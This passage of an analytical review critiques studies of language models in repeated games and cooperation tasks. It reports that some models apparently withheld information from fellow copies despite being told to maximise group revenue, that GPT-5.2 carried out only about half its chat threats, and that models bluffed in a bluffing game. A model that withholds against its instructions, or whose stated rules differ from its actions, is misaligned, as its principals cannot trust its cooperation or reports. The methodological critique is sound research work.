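*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested language models in a setting with no dilemma. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required pieces of information held by other copies. The sender lost nothing by sending a piece, and the prompt told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. In one version, the system automatically requested every missing piece, so each copy's main job was to answer requests. In another, the system automatically answered every request, so the copies only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a share of what perfect play achieves, for five of the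 eight models.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini were able to do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but could not do its own part well. As evidence, they report that explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and that a small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

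The result for o3-mini is odd, though. In normal play its copies answered about 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks. When the system made the requests for them, performance fell to 17%. A model that preferred to withhold information should have withheld it in both versions. The automated system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many messages badly, which would be a failure of competence. The effect of the bonus suggests that willingness also mattered, but the two automated versions do not separate competence from willingness as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues claim.

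They also report that capability did not predict performance in normal play, with a correlation of 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from public goods games, in which models trained to reason were less cooperative than others. The paper also infers that any cooperation must come from an inherent tendency, since the prompts did not suggest cooperative goals. That doesn't follow, because remembered text, a misread game or an expectation that others will reciprocate could also produce cooperation.

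### GPT-5.2 at a single continuation probability

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is a careful study that reveals much about a model's behaviour but does not identify its cause. In the experiment, people played seven supergames against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The study had 234 participants in all, including some who played each other. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and δ was always 0.8.

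GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of supergames, whether or not it could chat with its partner. Without chat, it was the first to defect in only 0.4% of the supergames in which cooperation broke down. It retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average, so its cooperation depended on what its partner did. People were less cooperative, opening with cooperation in 50% to 65% of supergames without chat.

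With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.35 and risk dominant from about 0.65. The basin of Always Defect at δ = 0.8 is 0.27, so a selfish agent that gave its partner even a one in three chance of playing Grim should have opened with cooperation. An altruist, or an agent with a habit of starting politely, would have done the same. Anwar and Georgalos kept δ constant, which was sensible for studying how people respond to an AI partner. Testing whether incentives mattered to GPT-5.2 would require running the same payoffs at lower values of δ, such as 0.3, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, and 0.5, where it is an equilibrium but not risk dominant.

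The experiment also shows why a scripted partner should sometimes defect. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish Always Cooperate, Grim and tit-for-tat, and when people could chat with GPT-5.2, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos therefore treat their estimates as descriptions of play, not as the rules players would follow after a defection.

We also can't simply read the model's strategy from what it wrote. When players could chat before every round, partners' defections tested 108 threats to punish, and speakers carried out only half of them. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as a finding about their participants, but their breakdown by speaker implies that GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in that treatment. Forgiving a partner after a conversation may be sensible, but it makes a stated rule weak evidence of what the model will do.

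The model started each supergame with no memory of the previous ones, and its instructions did not mention that there were others. The natural human comparison is therefore a person in her first supergame, even when the model's opponent was playing her seventh.

### A game with no stated ending

An agent can respond to the chance of another round only if it knows that chance. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier study of seven models, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every game lasted 15 rounds. The prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about when the game would end.

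The first version of the study compared the models' cooperation with a prediction of constant defection, which applies only to players who know which round is last. With these payoffs and a Grim partner, a model that always assumed at least an even chance of another round could reasonably cooperate throughout, but one that was sure the game would stop at round ten would do best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Since nobody told the models what to assume about when the game would end, their cooperation rate of 89% to 95% was neither an error nor a success. The corrected version reports the rate without an equilibrium benchmark.

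The audit also found that some models had used up the experimenters' limit on answer length with hidden reasoning before giving a choice. The software recorded these empty answers as defections. This happened in 78% of the rounds played by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the first version had credited Kimi K2 with strategically timed defection. An agent that looks like agent C may therefore not have chosen anything. Anyone who runs the test should check the raw answers before interpreting the slope.

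In a separate bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several theories of how the models chose. A fixed tendency to bluff, estimated for each model, predicted new choices at least as well as any theory based on equilibrium or on imperfect responses to payoffs. This is evidence that the models bluffed out of habit, though the game is quite unlike the prisoner's dilemma. They also caution that they can't separate their measure of how sharply a model responds to payoffs from the effect of the randomness setting used to generate its answers, and that testing claims about how models reason about opponents would require scripted partners.

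### When is a habit a preference?

A critic could object that no pattern of choices shows what caused it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* makes this point about its own results, saying that the rules models stated fitted their choices but did not reveal what produced those choices. Yadav and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice rather than determine it.

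One way to tell calculation from preference is to look inside the model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* attributes cooperation to a mechanism that overrides equilibrium play. But internal evidence depends on the prompt, as behavioural evidence does, and the paper's main description of the prisoner's dilemma stated the equilibrium, a confound the paper discusses. A model that cooperates after reading that the equilibrium is to defect may be reacting to that statement. The paper's games with neutral labels are better evidence for the claim.

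Another critic could say that the distinction hardly matters. If a person cooperated under every wording and with every partner, even when they knew they would do worse for it, we would call that a preference, and it is not obvious why an AI agent's training should disqualify it. I think this is largely right, but it means we have to test whether the agent's disposition is stable. If the agent stops cooperating when someone rewrites the instructions, its earlier cooperation is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

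Models differ on that test. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways without changing its rules. When Claude Haiku 4.5 held a low number, and so had the most reason to bluff, it did so 58% to 59% of the time under all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 8% with the original description and 65% to 67% with the others. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the others made the range of permitted claims more prominent, so we can't say which change mattered. A researcher who had used only one description would have reported a characteristic bluffing rate for each model, but GPT-4o-mini's would have mostly reflected the prompt.
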